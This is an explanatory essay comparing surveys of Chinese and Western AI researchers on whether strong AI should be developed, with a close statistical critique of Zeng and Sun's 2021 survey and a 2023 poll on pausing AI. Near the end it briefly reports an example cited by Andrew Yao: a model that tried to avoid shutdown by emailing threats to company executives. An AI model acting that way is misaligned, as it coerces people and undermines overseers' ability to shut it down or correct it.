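# Should Strong AI Be Developed? Surveys of AI Researchers in China and the West

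## What is being asked when researchers are asked whether strong AI should be built?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect their views on what machines will be able to do and how this will affect other people. Most of these surveys deal with timing, usually the year in which machines will match people. In a few, the organisers also ask whether anyone should build such machines at all. The main Chinese example is a 2021 questionnaire on "strong AI" run by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Kang Sun of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. Surveys of researchers working mainly in North America and Europe have used other names for the machine and worded the question differently, so the percentages are hard to interpret without first clarifying the terms.

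### The machine in question

"Strong AI" began as a term in philosophy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with batches of Chinese text and English rules for matching some symbols to others. He eventually follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

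Many people in AI now use "strong AI" to mean a machine that can do what humans can do, whatever goes on inside it. A machine could fit this definition but not Searle's, or the reverse. The man in the room performs as well as a native speaker, so a machine like him could equal people at every task and still not be a mind. The programs Searle was writing about, however, were very limited. His main example, by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a customer and a burnt hamburger. Believers in strong AI held that it literally understood the stories, so in their sense strong AI already existed in 1980. Some later writers don't separate the two senses. *An overview of research on human-centered design* (Yue and Shyu, 2023), for example, treats strong AI and human-level AI as the same thing and credits Searle with the idea.

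The surveys concern strong AI in the ability sense. Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* defines several kinds of AI in order of increasing ability. Narrow AI does specific tasks and cannot extend itself to others. Autonomous AI can adapt to challenges from its environment, as animals do to varying degrees. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is autonomous AI that has reached the human level and can complete every task that humans can. Superintelligence is AGI that has surpassed humans in all aspects of intelligence. Strong AI includes both AGI and superintelligence.

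Because of that last step, someone who would welcome a machine as capable as a person, but not one far beyond any person, has no obvious way to answer a question that covers both. The ladder also includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, whereas other definitions leave it out. AGI usually means AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual tasks a human can, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in all or nearly all areas, but the details remain unsettled. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) preferred to avoid the term AGI because they found it too closely associated with human traits such as emotion and consciousness.

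Forecasting surveys often use a third name, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It appears in Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Depending on the survey, HLMI means a machine that can do every task, or only most human jobs, at least as well as people. The first definition is considerably more demanding. Both are about the work a machine can do, and neither requires it to have an inner life.

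Chinese also has two terms: 强人工智能 (*qiáng réngōng zhìnéng*), literally "strong artificial intelligence", and 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), "general artificial intelligence". Authors do not always distinguish between them. 刘 (Liu), 张 (Zhang) and colleagues (2021) gloss 强人工智能 as "AGI" in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper on the security risks of advanced AI. Their co-author Tiejun Huang also took part in the initial discussions for Zeng and Sun's survey.

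Searle's sense reappears elsewhere, for example in the government-issued *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry. The Chinese text, *人工智能标准化白皮书*, describes 强人工智能 as machines that truly think and are sentient and self-aware. It then uses both 强人工智能 and 通用人工智能 for AI that reaches the human level, adapts to its surroundings and is self-aware. By contrast, Hannas and colleagues, who examined hundreds of Chinese documents, concluded that 通用人工智能 refers to broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, equal it or exceed it. 李 (Li), in *新一代人工智能十问*, a list of ten questions about the next generation of AI, leaves open whether general intelligence has to be strong. A respondent who reads "strong AI" in Chinese may therefore picture either a very able machine or a conscious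 one.

### Four kinds of question

Even with the machine fixed, "what do you think of strong AI?" can be at least four questions.

One question is whether strong AI is feasible. Zeng and Sun ask, "Do you think Strong AI can be achieved?" Answering yes doesn't commit the respondent to a date, so someone who expects the work to take a thousand years should still say yes.

A forecast question, such as "When do you expect Strong AI to be developed?", is about what will happen, when, or how likely it is, and events can eventually show whether an answer was good or bad. The answer to this example depends on the technology, but also on money, laws and how hard people try. Questions about danger are mostly forecast questions too, including whether strong AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. AI Impacts' *2022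 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warned respondents that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses".

"Do you think Strong AI should be developed?" is a normative question, one about what ought to be done, so events alone cannot settle it. If strong AI arrives and half the world likes the result, people can still disagree about whether it was right to build it.

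Some questions are about pace. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence surveyed people in China about that letter in *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). A person can support or oppose a pause without having decided whether strong AI should ever exist. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", Zeng gave an interview on why safety should be the top priority, prompted by a later open letter that called for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence.

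A hypothetical researcher, Lin, is confident that strong AI can be built because she sees nothing in the brain that engineers could not match in some other material. She thinks it should be built because she expects it to cure diseases that human scientists will not cure alone. But she believes that nobody yet knows how to keep it under control. She puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five if laboratories build it within ten years, and at one in a hundred if they take forty years and spend much of that time on safety.

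A bare yes-or-no question about whether strong AI should be developed doesn't specify when, so researchers who agree with each other can give different answers. Suppose a researcher, Lin, answers "yes" both to whether strong AI is feasible and to whether it should be developed, but would also sign a petition to slow the whole field down. By the second "yes", she means "at some point, once it is safe". The survey counts her with a colleague who answers "yes" because he wants strong AI next year, even though they disagree. A third researcher, who shares all of Lin's opinions but takes the question to be about building it now, answers "no".

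### Why ask researchers?

AI researchers are well placed to judge whether strong AI is feasible because they know the methods firsthand, including the failures that are never publicized. Their advantage is smaller in forecasting, since building a system takes different skills from predicting what a whole industry will do, but they still start with better information than most people. They are also the people who would build strong AI, so their opinion of a project partly indicates whether they will work on it.

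It is less clear what researchers' expertise adds on the normative question. Whether to build strong AI depends on what would probably happen and on how to weigh it. Two engineers could agree on the odds of catastrophe and the likely benefits and still disagree about whether to build it, because only one of them would accept a small chance of extinction in return for a large gain. They might also disagree about whether people alive today may take that chance on behalf of future generations. Training in machine learning does not help with either dispute. Researchers also have careers in the field, which gives them a stake in the answer.

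Chinese writers have raised the same difficulty. 王 (Wang) and 张 (Zhang) (2026), in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, argue that not everything AI makes possible ought to be done. They suggest that technical specialists, company managers and officials may lean towards benefit (福), while humanities scholars and the general public lean towards virtue (德). This is a philosophical expectation, and they offer no measurements to support it. They want specialists and ethicists to assess projects together, because a focus on benefit can hide an ethical problem and outsiders may miss the issue that matters when it is buried in the technology. The 2018 white paper, as translated in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018), similarly says that ethical requirements for AI rest on deep thinking and broad consensus among the public, and that engineers and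 design teams tend to ignore ethical issues.

Researchers' answers are still useful, because many disagreements about what should be done turn out to be disagreements about what would happen, and specialists are worth hearing on that. But a majority in favour of building strong AI would be evidence only of what researchers favour. Any conclusion about what a society ought to do would need a further argument.

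### Who answers, and how much a percentage can bear

Survey organisers normally start with a sampling frame, the list of people from which they choose whom to invite. The frame might be the authors at a conference or the members of a professional society. The response rate is the number who answer divided by the number invited.

The sampling frame and the response rate can matter more than the total number of answers. PT-AI, the website of a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, gives the response rates for Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups. Overall, 170 of 549 people answered, or 31%. The rate was 65% (72 of 111) among participants in conferences on AGI, but 10% (26 of 250) in the Greek association for AI. The AGI participants therefore made up a fifth of those invited and over two-fifths of those who answered, while the Greek association made up nearly half of those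 invited and about 15% of those who answered. Pooling the four groups gives the most weight to people who already took AGI seriously enough to attend a conference on it.

Self-selection distorts a survey's results when people who choose to answer differ from those who do not. The distortion can be worse in a convenience sample, which consists of whoever was easy to reach or volunteered. For example, Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked every reader of a public web page for their views on the future of AI. Zeng and Sun also released their questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging service WeChat. The response rate to an open link can't be calculated because there is no list of people invited.

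Chance matters too. If the organisers draw people at random and a share *p* of the *n* who answer say yes, statisticians commonly report a 95% confidence interval around that share:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the share would vary from one random draw to the next. The middle 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. If the organisers repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. Suppose 150 of 250 respondents say yes. Then *p* is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.031, and the interval runs from roughly 54% to 66%. Halving its width would take four times as many answers. The *n* is the number of people who answered that question, which can be well below the survey's total number of respondents. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert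 Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), for instance, each participant received a random subset of the questions.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose those 250 answers came from a frame of 1,000 researchers, exactly half of whom think strong AI should be built. Supporters find the topic exciting, and 30% of them reply, compared with 20% of opponents. The result is 150 yeses and 100 noes, with an interval of 54% to 66%, which excludes the true figure of 50%. Inviting 10,000 researchers with the same split and response rates would not help. It would bring in 2,500 answers, still 60% of them yes, and narrow the interval to about 58% to 62%.

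## What did the 2021 survey in China find, and how far can it be trusted?

Yi Zeng and Kang Sun ran their survey on strong AI from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and published the results in March 2023. Zeng, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun is a research fellow. Zeng has since become more prominent in AI policy. According to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore, he is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a board member of China's national committee on governing next-generation AI, and an expert on a United Nations advisory body.

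### How the survey worked

The questionnaire had 13 questions, which people could answer on a phone or a computer. Zeng and Sun put it online for anyone to fill in. Their team also posted it on WeChat Moments, the feed where WeChat users see what their contacts share, and passed it around in groups of friends. Respondents answered anonymously and could skip any question. The team received 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032. Zeng and Sun do not explain what made a questionnaire invalid.

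The team asked several yes-or-no questions about whether strong AI can be achieved, whether it should be developed, whether it poses existential risks to humans, whether humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it, and whether it can coexist harmoniously with humans. They also asked when respondents expected strong AI and invited them to describe its risks and benefits in their own words.

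The team recruited one group of respondents separately. Tiejun Huang, who led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, helped to approach organisations that could recruit experts. Invitations went out through his academy, the China Computer Federation, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Association of Automation. Sixty-three respondents held honours from these bodies, such as a fellowship or the title of distinguished scholar. Zeng and Sun also give 63 as the number of experts invited. Either all of them took part, which would be very unusual for a survey, or 63 is the number who accepted and the number of invitations is unknown.

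### Who answered

The sample included 146 AI scholars (14.15%), 152 people in AI research and development (14.73%), 282 people from other natural sciences (27.33%) and 55 from the humanities and social sciences (5.33%). The largest group, 397 people (38.47%), had other professions. The head counts are calculated from the percentages Zeng and Sun report.

Only 298 of the 1,032 respondents, or about 29%, therefore worked in AI. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng and Sun's description of the survey as mainly covering "young and middle-aged AI-related students and scholars", along with participants from other fields. The survey had no separate category for students. Some of the 146 AI scholars may have been in their first year of graduate school, and some AI students may have listed themselves under other professions. Zeng and Sun also do not break down the respondents by age, region or employer,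 or say how many of the 63 honoured experts were in each of the five professional groups.

### Should strong AI be developed?

Of the 1,032 respondents, 796 (77.13%) said that strong AI should be developed. The share was 79.03% among the experts with academic honours. Of the five professional groups, scholars in the humanities and social sciences had the lowest share, at 63.64%.

Zeng and Sun give the AI scholars' answer, the number most relevant to a study of AI researchers, only in a chart. Readers can learn little more from the text than that it was higher than 63.64%. Zeng and Sun write that AI scholars and practitioners were more optimistic about the development of strong AI than people in other fields. If that applies to this question, the share among the 298 people working in AI was above the overall average of 77.13%. But "optimistic" may refer to whether strong AI can be achieved,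 which the survey asked separately. The 77.13% average covers all respondents, seven out of ten of whom worked outside AI.

The overall percentages for development, existential risk and the two coexistence questions all correspond to whole numbers of people out of the full sample of 1,032. The honoured group had 63 members, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 62, or out of 61 on existential risk. The most likely explanation is that Zeng and Sun left out blank answers when they calculated the honoured group's shares but included them for the whole sample. If so, some of the 236 people who did not say yes to developing strong AI may have left the question blank, and the share of yeses among those who answered would be slightly higher than 77.13%.

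### Existential risk and coexistence

Of all respondents, 68.41% (706 people) said that strong AI poses an existential risk, so many must have wanted it developed while believing that it endangers humanity. Among the honoured experts, the share was 72.13% (44 of 61). This is a little surprising, because Zeng and Sun report that belief in the risk was more common outside the field of AI than within it, and the bodies that honoured these experts work on AI, computing and automation.

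The question did not measure how large a risk respondents had in mind. Zeng and Sun defined six terms, from narrow AI to strong AI, but not existential risk. A respondent could answer yes whether they put the chance of human extinction at 1% or 90%. Someone thinking of mass unemployment or the loss of human dignity might also have said yes.

Most respondents also expected humans and strong AI to get along. Zeng and Sun report in one passage that 68.51% believed humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI and 68.99% believed strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans, but they swap the two percentages in a later passage. The mistake matters little in practice, because the percentages represent 707 and 712 people, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely against the data. Some respondents added that harmony would depend mainly on humans.

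Even with the lower coexistence figure, at least 381 people must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with humans (706 + 707 − 1,032 = 381). These answers are compatible, since a person can think that both a good outcome and a terrible one are possible. The 68.41% who said strong AI poses an existential risk therefore cannot be treated as the share who expect disaster.

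### The reasons people gave

When the team asked about the benefits of strong AI, 754 people (73.06%) named some. Another 41 (3.97%) said there were none, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms were greater, and the remaining 237 left the question blank. The most common answer was that strong AI would greatly increase productivity by replacing or enhancing human abilities, including mental work, repetitive work and organisation. Others mentioned a more convenient life, machines that take over dangerous jobs, and the exploration of unknown fields. A few worried that people would become lazier.

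The honoured experts gave similar reasons for developing strong AI. They wanted it to take over advanced intellectual work, reduce people's workloads and help prevent natural disasters. Some also hoped it would help humans understand and surpass themselves, or explore the universe.

When asked about the risks, respondents most often wrote about losing control of the technology. Some feared that strong AI would challenge or destroy humanity, and others feared that it would enslave or rule people, using phrases such as "machine tyranny". Many had more familiar worries, such as unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. The honoured experts who saw an existential risk mentioned the lack of any trustworthy guarantee, the possibility that machines would become self-aware, and competition with humans for resources. They also listed an unlimited lifespan and attacks on people who do not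 share the machine's ideology.

These comments are useful for showing what people had in mind, but Zeng and Sun do not say how many people gave each reason or how the team sorted the answers. The comments also show that some respondents confused whether strong AI can be achieved with whether it should be. When explaining why it could not be achieved, some gave technical reasons, such as the complexity of the human brain, but others cited risk, ethics and public opinion, which are reasons for not building it. Some respondents may also have said no to developing strong AI because they thought it was unachievable and therefore a waste of time.

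### What chance alone could explain

Many of the differences between groups amount to a handful of people. The simple formula for a 95% confidence interval works less well with samples this small, because it relies on the observed share to estimate the standard error. Statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval. It consists of every possible true share for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of answers and *z* = 1.96, its ends are:

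( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Of the 62 honoured experts, 49 wanted strong AI developed, so *p* is 0.790 and *z*²/*n* is 0.062. The interval is centred on 0.773 with a half-width of 0.100, so it runs from about 67% to 87%. The table gives intervals for the other results, calculated with the same formula as if each group were a random sample.

| Question | Group | Yes | Share | 95% interval |
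|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be developed | Everyone | 796 of 1,032 | 77.13% | 74–80% |
| Should be developed | Honoured experts | 49 of 62 | 79.03% | 67–87% |
| Should be developed | Humanities and social sciences | 35 of 55 | 63.64% | 50–75% |
| Poses existential risks | Everyone | 706 of 1,032 | 68.41% | 66–71% |
| Poses existential risks | Honoured experts | 44 of 61 | 72.13% | 60–82% |
| Humans are willing to coexist | Honoured experts | 47 of 62 | 75.81% | 64–85% |
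| Strong AI can coexist | Honoured experts | 43 of 62 | 69.35% | 57–79% |

The honoured experts' answers were not measurably different from those of the whole sample. On whether strong AI should be developed, they were less than two points above the whole sample. Each person in the group of 62 accounts for 1.6 points, so one different answer could have almost closed the gap. On existential risk, the gap of nearly four points amounts to about two people. Zeng and Sun describe the honoured group's belief in human willingness to coexist as "clearly higher" than average, but that gap amounts to only about four people, and the group's interval of 64% to 85% includes the average of 69%.

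The result for the humanities and social sciences is harder to dismiss. In that group, 35 of 55 people (63.6%) said yes, compared with 761 of the other 977 (77.9%). If both were random samples, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference would run from about 1 to 27 points, which only just excludes zero. However, Zeng and Sun singled out this group because it had the lowest share of the five, and one group could have a noticeably low share by chance. The evidence is borderline once we allow for that. The gap between the humanities scholars and the honoured experts is slightly wider, at 15 points, but both groups are so small that the interval runs from about −1 to 32.

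Zeng and Sun conclude that scholars in the humanities and social sciences are more concerned about ethics and safety than people in other fields. They may well be right, but the difference depends on about eight people. Zeng and Sun also do not break down the reasons by profession, so these scholars could also have differed because they saw less use for strong AI.

### Why the real error is larger

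These intervals don't account for self-selection, which is probably the largest source of error in a convenience sample like this one, where most respondents came across a link and chose to click it.

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose there is some population that the survey ought to represent, and that supporters and opponents of strong AI answer at different rates. Then:

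observed odds = true odds × (supporters' response rate ÷ opponents' response rate)

The survey received 796 yeses and 236 other answers, which gives odds of about 3.4 supporters for each opponent. If supporters were one and a half times as likely to answer as opponents, the true share of supporters would be 69%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 63%. If opponents were twice as likely to answer, it would be 87%. These assumptions are not extreme, yet they produce a range far wider than the nominal interval of 74% to 80%.

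If the population were evenly split, supporters would have to be 3.4 times as likely as opponents to answer to produce the observed result. That is possible, since an online questionnaire about strong AI will appeal to people who are excited by it, but it would be a large difference. Most of the sort of people the link reached therefore probably do support developing strong AI. Two other majorities are less secure. A ratio of 2.2 could produce the majority who saw an existential risk, and a ratio of 1.75 could produce the humanities scholars' majority in favour of development.

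It is hard to tell which way the bias ran. The organisers study the ethics and governance of AI, so their WeChat contacts may have been more alert to danger than the average engineer. People who think strong AI is a fantasy may not have bothered to answer. Enthusiasts and worriers could both be over-represented. The errors would then partly cancel out on the question of whether to build strong AI, but the survey would overstate how many people hold strong views about it.

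WeChat adds another problem because friends tend to resemble one another, so twenty answers from one chat group carry less information than twenty from strangers. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. If the answers came in clusters of 20 with a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9. The 1,032 answers would then be equivalent to about 356 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 77% would grow from about 2.6 points to 4.4. These numbers are only illustrative, because Zeng and Sun do not report how respondents found the link.

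Other surveys are easier to trust. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Because the team had contacted identifiable researchers, they could check whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, collected answers from 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, a total within a few people of Zeng and Sun's. Their results apply only to two elite universities, but the population they were trying to describe is clear.

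The questionnaire was anonymous, so it may have drawn more honest answers than an interview would. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three senior scientists, shrewd people in China generally avoid publicly voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines. But the survey also relied on respondents to describe their own professions truthfully, and Zeng and Sun mention no check on whether the same person answered twice.

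### What a "yes" could mean

A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish hesitant respondents from certain ones. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers rated statements about AI that has experiences of its own, from −2 (strongest disagreement) to 2 (strongest agreement). They tended to disagree that developers should never build such systems (average −0.70), but were almost exactly neutral on whether developers should actively try to build them (0.06). They agreed most strongly that developers should put safeguards in place now (0.79). The subject is different from strong AI, but a researcher who opposes a permanent ban and has no wish to press ahead could reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether strong AI should be developed. A survey that offers only those two answers would not show that the strongest agreement is on safeguards.

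*Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on AI in China, points out that the World Risk Poll, an international survey of the general public, recorded very many "don't know" answers in China and strikingly few in the United States. If respondents in China are readier to say that they don't know, a questionnaire that pushes them to choose will hide more uncertainty there than in the United States. Corvino and Li allowed for degrees of agreement when they asked students whether AI would do more good than harm. Four-fifths agreed, some strongly, and only 7.5% disagreed, which leaves about one student in eight in between.

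The English wording of the question also varies. In Zeng and Sun's chart it is "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?", but they introduce the project as a survey on whether "we can and need to achieve" strong AI. Their foreword also refers to its "feasibility and necessity". A respondent who thought strong AI was acceptable to build but unnecessary might say yes when asked whether it should be developed and no when asked whether it is needed. If the Chinese questionnaire asked about necessity, 77% would be a more striking result than the English suggests.

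The survey's largest problem is that it used the term "strong AI" for both AGI and superintelligence. Zeng now distinguishes sharply between them. In his 2026 interview in China Daily, he described AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses that approaches or reaches the human level. He said superintelligence would be more like a living being, with its own consciousness and much thinking that humans couldn't understand, and would be harder to control. He added that the current method of teaching human values to AI, in which people rate its answers, would probably fail with superintelligence.

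Because the survey allowed only one answer for both AGI and superintelligence, support for AGI alone might have been well above 77% and support for superintelligence well below it. The results set no lower limit on support for superintelligence, since everyone who said yes could have been picturing a very capable tool and opposed anything smarter than people. The answers on risk have the same problem. Some respondents may have been thinking of superintelligence when they said that strong AI endangers humanity, and of AGI when they said that it should be developed.

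Zeng's own definition of AGI also seems to have changed, since the survey defined it as a form of autonomous AI and Zeng described it as a tool in the interview. If the 2021 respondents read the survey's definitions, they may have been judging something more independent than what Zeng now means by AGI. Zeng and Sun do not say whether the questionnaire displayed the definitions.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence still matters in China. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports an outside observer's impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Others also tend to drop the survey's joint term when they report its results. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (Concordia Consulting, 2023) cites an unnamed survey, almost certainly this one, as finding that the Chinese public and AI scholars see existential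 risks from AGI but still want it developed. The summary does not mention that the question also covered superintelligence.

### Does the early date help?

In their foreword, Zeng and Sun argue that the delay in publication makes the results more valuable. Fewer people had heard of strong AI or AGI in mid-2021 than in March 2023, so the answers should be closer to what respondents originally thought. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a great deal of public argument came between those dates. A survey in 2023 would have picked up opinions that people had just read in the news.

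The typical respondent in 2021 was unlikely to be repeating an established Chinese position. According to Concordia, the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 led more Chinese academics to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but the topic was still too uncommon to get its own session at either of the country's two main AI conferences. By 2023 it had become a regular subject of debate there.

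The argument is weaker for the specialists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang, who helped with the survey, had written about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans, but admitted that it might turn out to be an angel or a devil. He also co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which traced the dangers of AGI to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. Experts invited through Huang's academy may well have known these ideas. The wider public had also been exposed to the subject. Zeng and Sun's own references include news stories from 2014 and 2015 about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

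Any respondents who were new to the topic may have given a first reaction rather than a considered opinion, and might have answered differently a month later. Zeng and Sun asked only once, so they could not separate firm views from passing ones. Even if these early answers were free of media influence, they might be a poor guide to what the same people would conclude after an hour's thought.

The results are also dated. In October 2023, Concordia already complained that surveys of Chinese public opinion on advanced AI were outdated, had few participants and often asked imprecise questions. The 2021 respondents had not used ChatGPT or anything like it. Their answers are evidence of what one group of people in China thought before the technology became part of ordinary life, and it would take a new survey to find out whether they still think so.

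### What Zeng and Sun concluded

Zeng and Sun conclude that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the views of the majority in their survey, who look forward to its benefits. But they argue that methods for dealing with the ethical problems may not be ready by the time strong AI arrives, so research on them should start early and involve the whole of society. They also want countries not to use strong AI as a weapon or as a means for the strong to bully the weak.

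Their statement about the majority is true of the 1,032 people who answered, if "preventing" means stopping strong AI for good. It does not cover a temporary ban or a slower pace, because the team did not report asking about either. Like the hypothetical Lin, someone who said yes in 2021 could still support a ban until strong AI is safe. Zeng's more recent position is close to this. In the China Daily interview, he said it was better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick success. He also called on the countries with the most advanced AI to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence while there are no rules for it.

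## What other evidence is there of what Chinese AI researchers think?

Nobody appears to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers in 2025 or 2026 on whether strong AI should be built. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, November 2025) still cited Zeng and Sun's results as the latest data. The other evidence is patchier. Some AI researchers answered a poll on a related question, some senior scientists have stated their views in public, and outsiders have described the mood in Chinese laboratories. There are also surveys of students and the general public, who are further removed from AI development.

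### The 2023 poll on a pause

Zeng, Sun and two colleagues ran their poll on the pause letter within days of its publication in March 2023. The letter applied to systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. By 4 April, according to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled in the anonymous online questionnaire. The team thanked scholars, people in industry and members of the public for taking part. It did not explain how it found them, so this was probably another convenience sample.

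Of the 566, 27.39% supported the pause described in the letter, and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large AI models. In total, 33.04% (187 people) supported a pause and 30.57% (173 people) opposed one. A further 29.51% thought that a pause would not work, and the team does not account for the remaining 7%. Even if this had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the gap between support and opposition would run from about −4 to 9 percentage points, so the survey does not show which view is more common.

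This poll is more informative than a yes-or-no question because respondents could say that a pause would not work. Some of the 167 people who chose that option might have welcomed a pause if they had believed that laboratories would obey it. Others dismissed the whole appeal as a show.

Among people who worked on large AI models, 45.71% opposed the pause, a higher share than among people in other fields. The team does not give the size of this group, but its percentages fit 70 people, 32 of whom were opposed. If that is right, about 28% of everyone else (141 of 496) opposed the pause. The 95% interval for the 17-point gap would be roughly 5 to 30 points, so chance alone probably does not explain it. Self-selection could, for example if model builders who were annoyed by the letter were especially keen to answer. However, more than 27% of the people in AI favoured some kind of pause.

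Respondents agreed much more about rules. Asked whether every large model used in social services should have a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance, 90.81% said yes. The share was 81.43% among people working on large models and 93.22% among other AI researchers. If 70 respondents worked on large models, at least 19 of them opposed the pause and supported the rules. But few people object to safety in the abstract, and the question did not specify who would write the framework or what it would cost.

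The written comments reveal more about why people disagreed. Supporters of a pause worried about opaque models, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence, and some said that nobody yet had an effective way to regulate the technology. Opponents argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that governance could proceed alongside development, or that no one could really make the field stop. Others objected because they considered large models overrated and did not believe they would lead to real intelligence, so they saw little worth pausing.

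### Doubts about language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public statements by leading figures at China's top AI institutes. It found widespread doubt that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could reach general AI by themselves. The scientists complained that the models use too much data and computing power, reason poorly, invent facts and have no direct experience of the physical world.

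Several of these critics are trying to build AGI, though their complaints could easily be mistaken for opposition to it. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is among the harshest. He compares China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He also calls general AI the original intention and "ultimate goal" of the field.

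In an interview reported in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), Zhu said that China should pursue "small data, big tasks" instead of relying on ever more data and computing power. He thinks a general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on values. He also sees those values as part of the answer to safety. According to Hannas and colleagues, he wants to replace after-the-fact corrections to a model's output with an internal value system that matches its users'. Zhu wants China to lead in general AI, and his argument is about how to build it.

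Other scientists see language models as a useful part of a larger system. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the AI company Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), thinks that there is still a long way to go in making models bigger, but that this does not guarantee general AI. He expects human-level AI to need some form of body. Tiejun Huang, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to build strong AI, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired systems and with machines that learn by acting on their surroundings. Zeng is developing a platform for general AI from artificial neurons that communicate in timed pulses, as biological neurons do.

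Hannas and colleagues also searched for papers, published since 2021 and written mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 78, dropped 15 as off topic, reviewed the rest and picked out 24 as examples of research on the models' weaknesses. Those papers came from almost all of the main institutions working on general AI, including Tsinghua, Peking University, Alibaba and Tencent. The doubts therefore appear in research papers as well as in interviews and speeches, but the search can't show how common they are, because Hannas and colleagues searched for papers on this subject and selected the ones that fitted.

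The choice of scientists matters even more for the question of whether to build strong AI. Someone who thought that nobody should build it would be unlikely to run an institute devoted to general AI, so statements by institute directors will make support look more widespread than it may be among ordinary researchers.

In his article, Fu confuses doubts about language models as a method with doubts about the goal of strong AI. He presents scepticism about language models as the prevailing consensus in China and cites Zeng and Sun's data as evidence that most experts have negative attitudes towards developing such models. But Zeng and Sun's survey was about strong AI, which most respondents wanted.

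### Warnings and signatures

Some well-known Chinese scientists have warned publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computing, has spoken of "existential risks" from large models. Fu recounts one of Yao's examples, in which a model tried to avoid a shutdown by emailing threats to company executives. Zeng told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He added that people have not yet given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and may take decades to find one.

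Zeng's remarks appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. It chose statements that suggest China might cooperate, so the collection is a useful record of what particular people said but can't be used to judge how typical they are. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a review of documents from both countries, describes the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. That seems fair, although the review did not count them.

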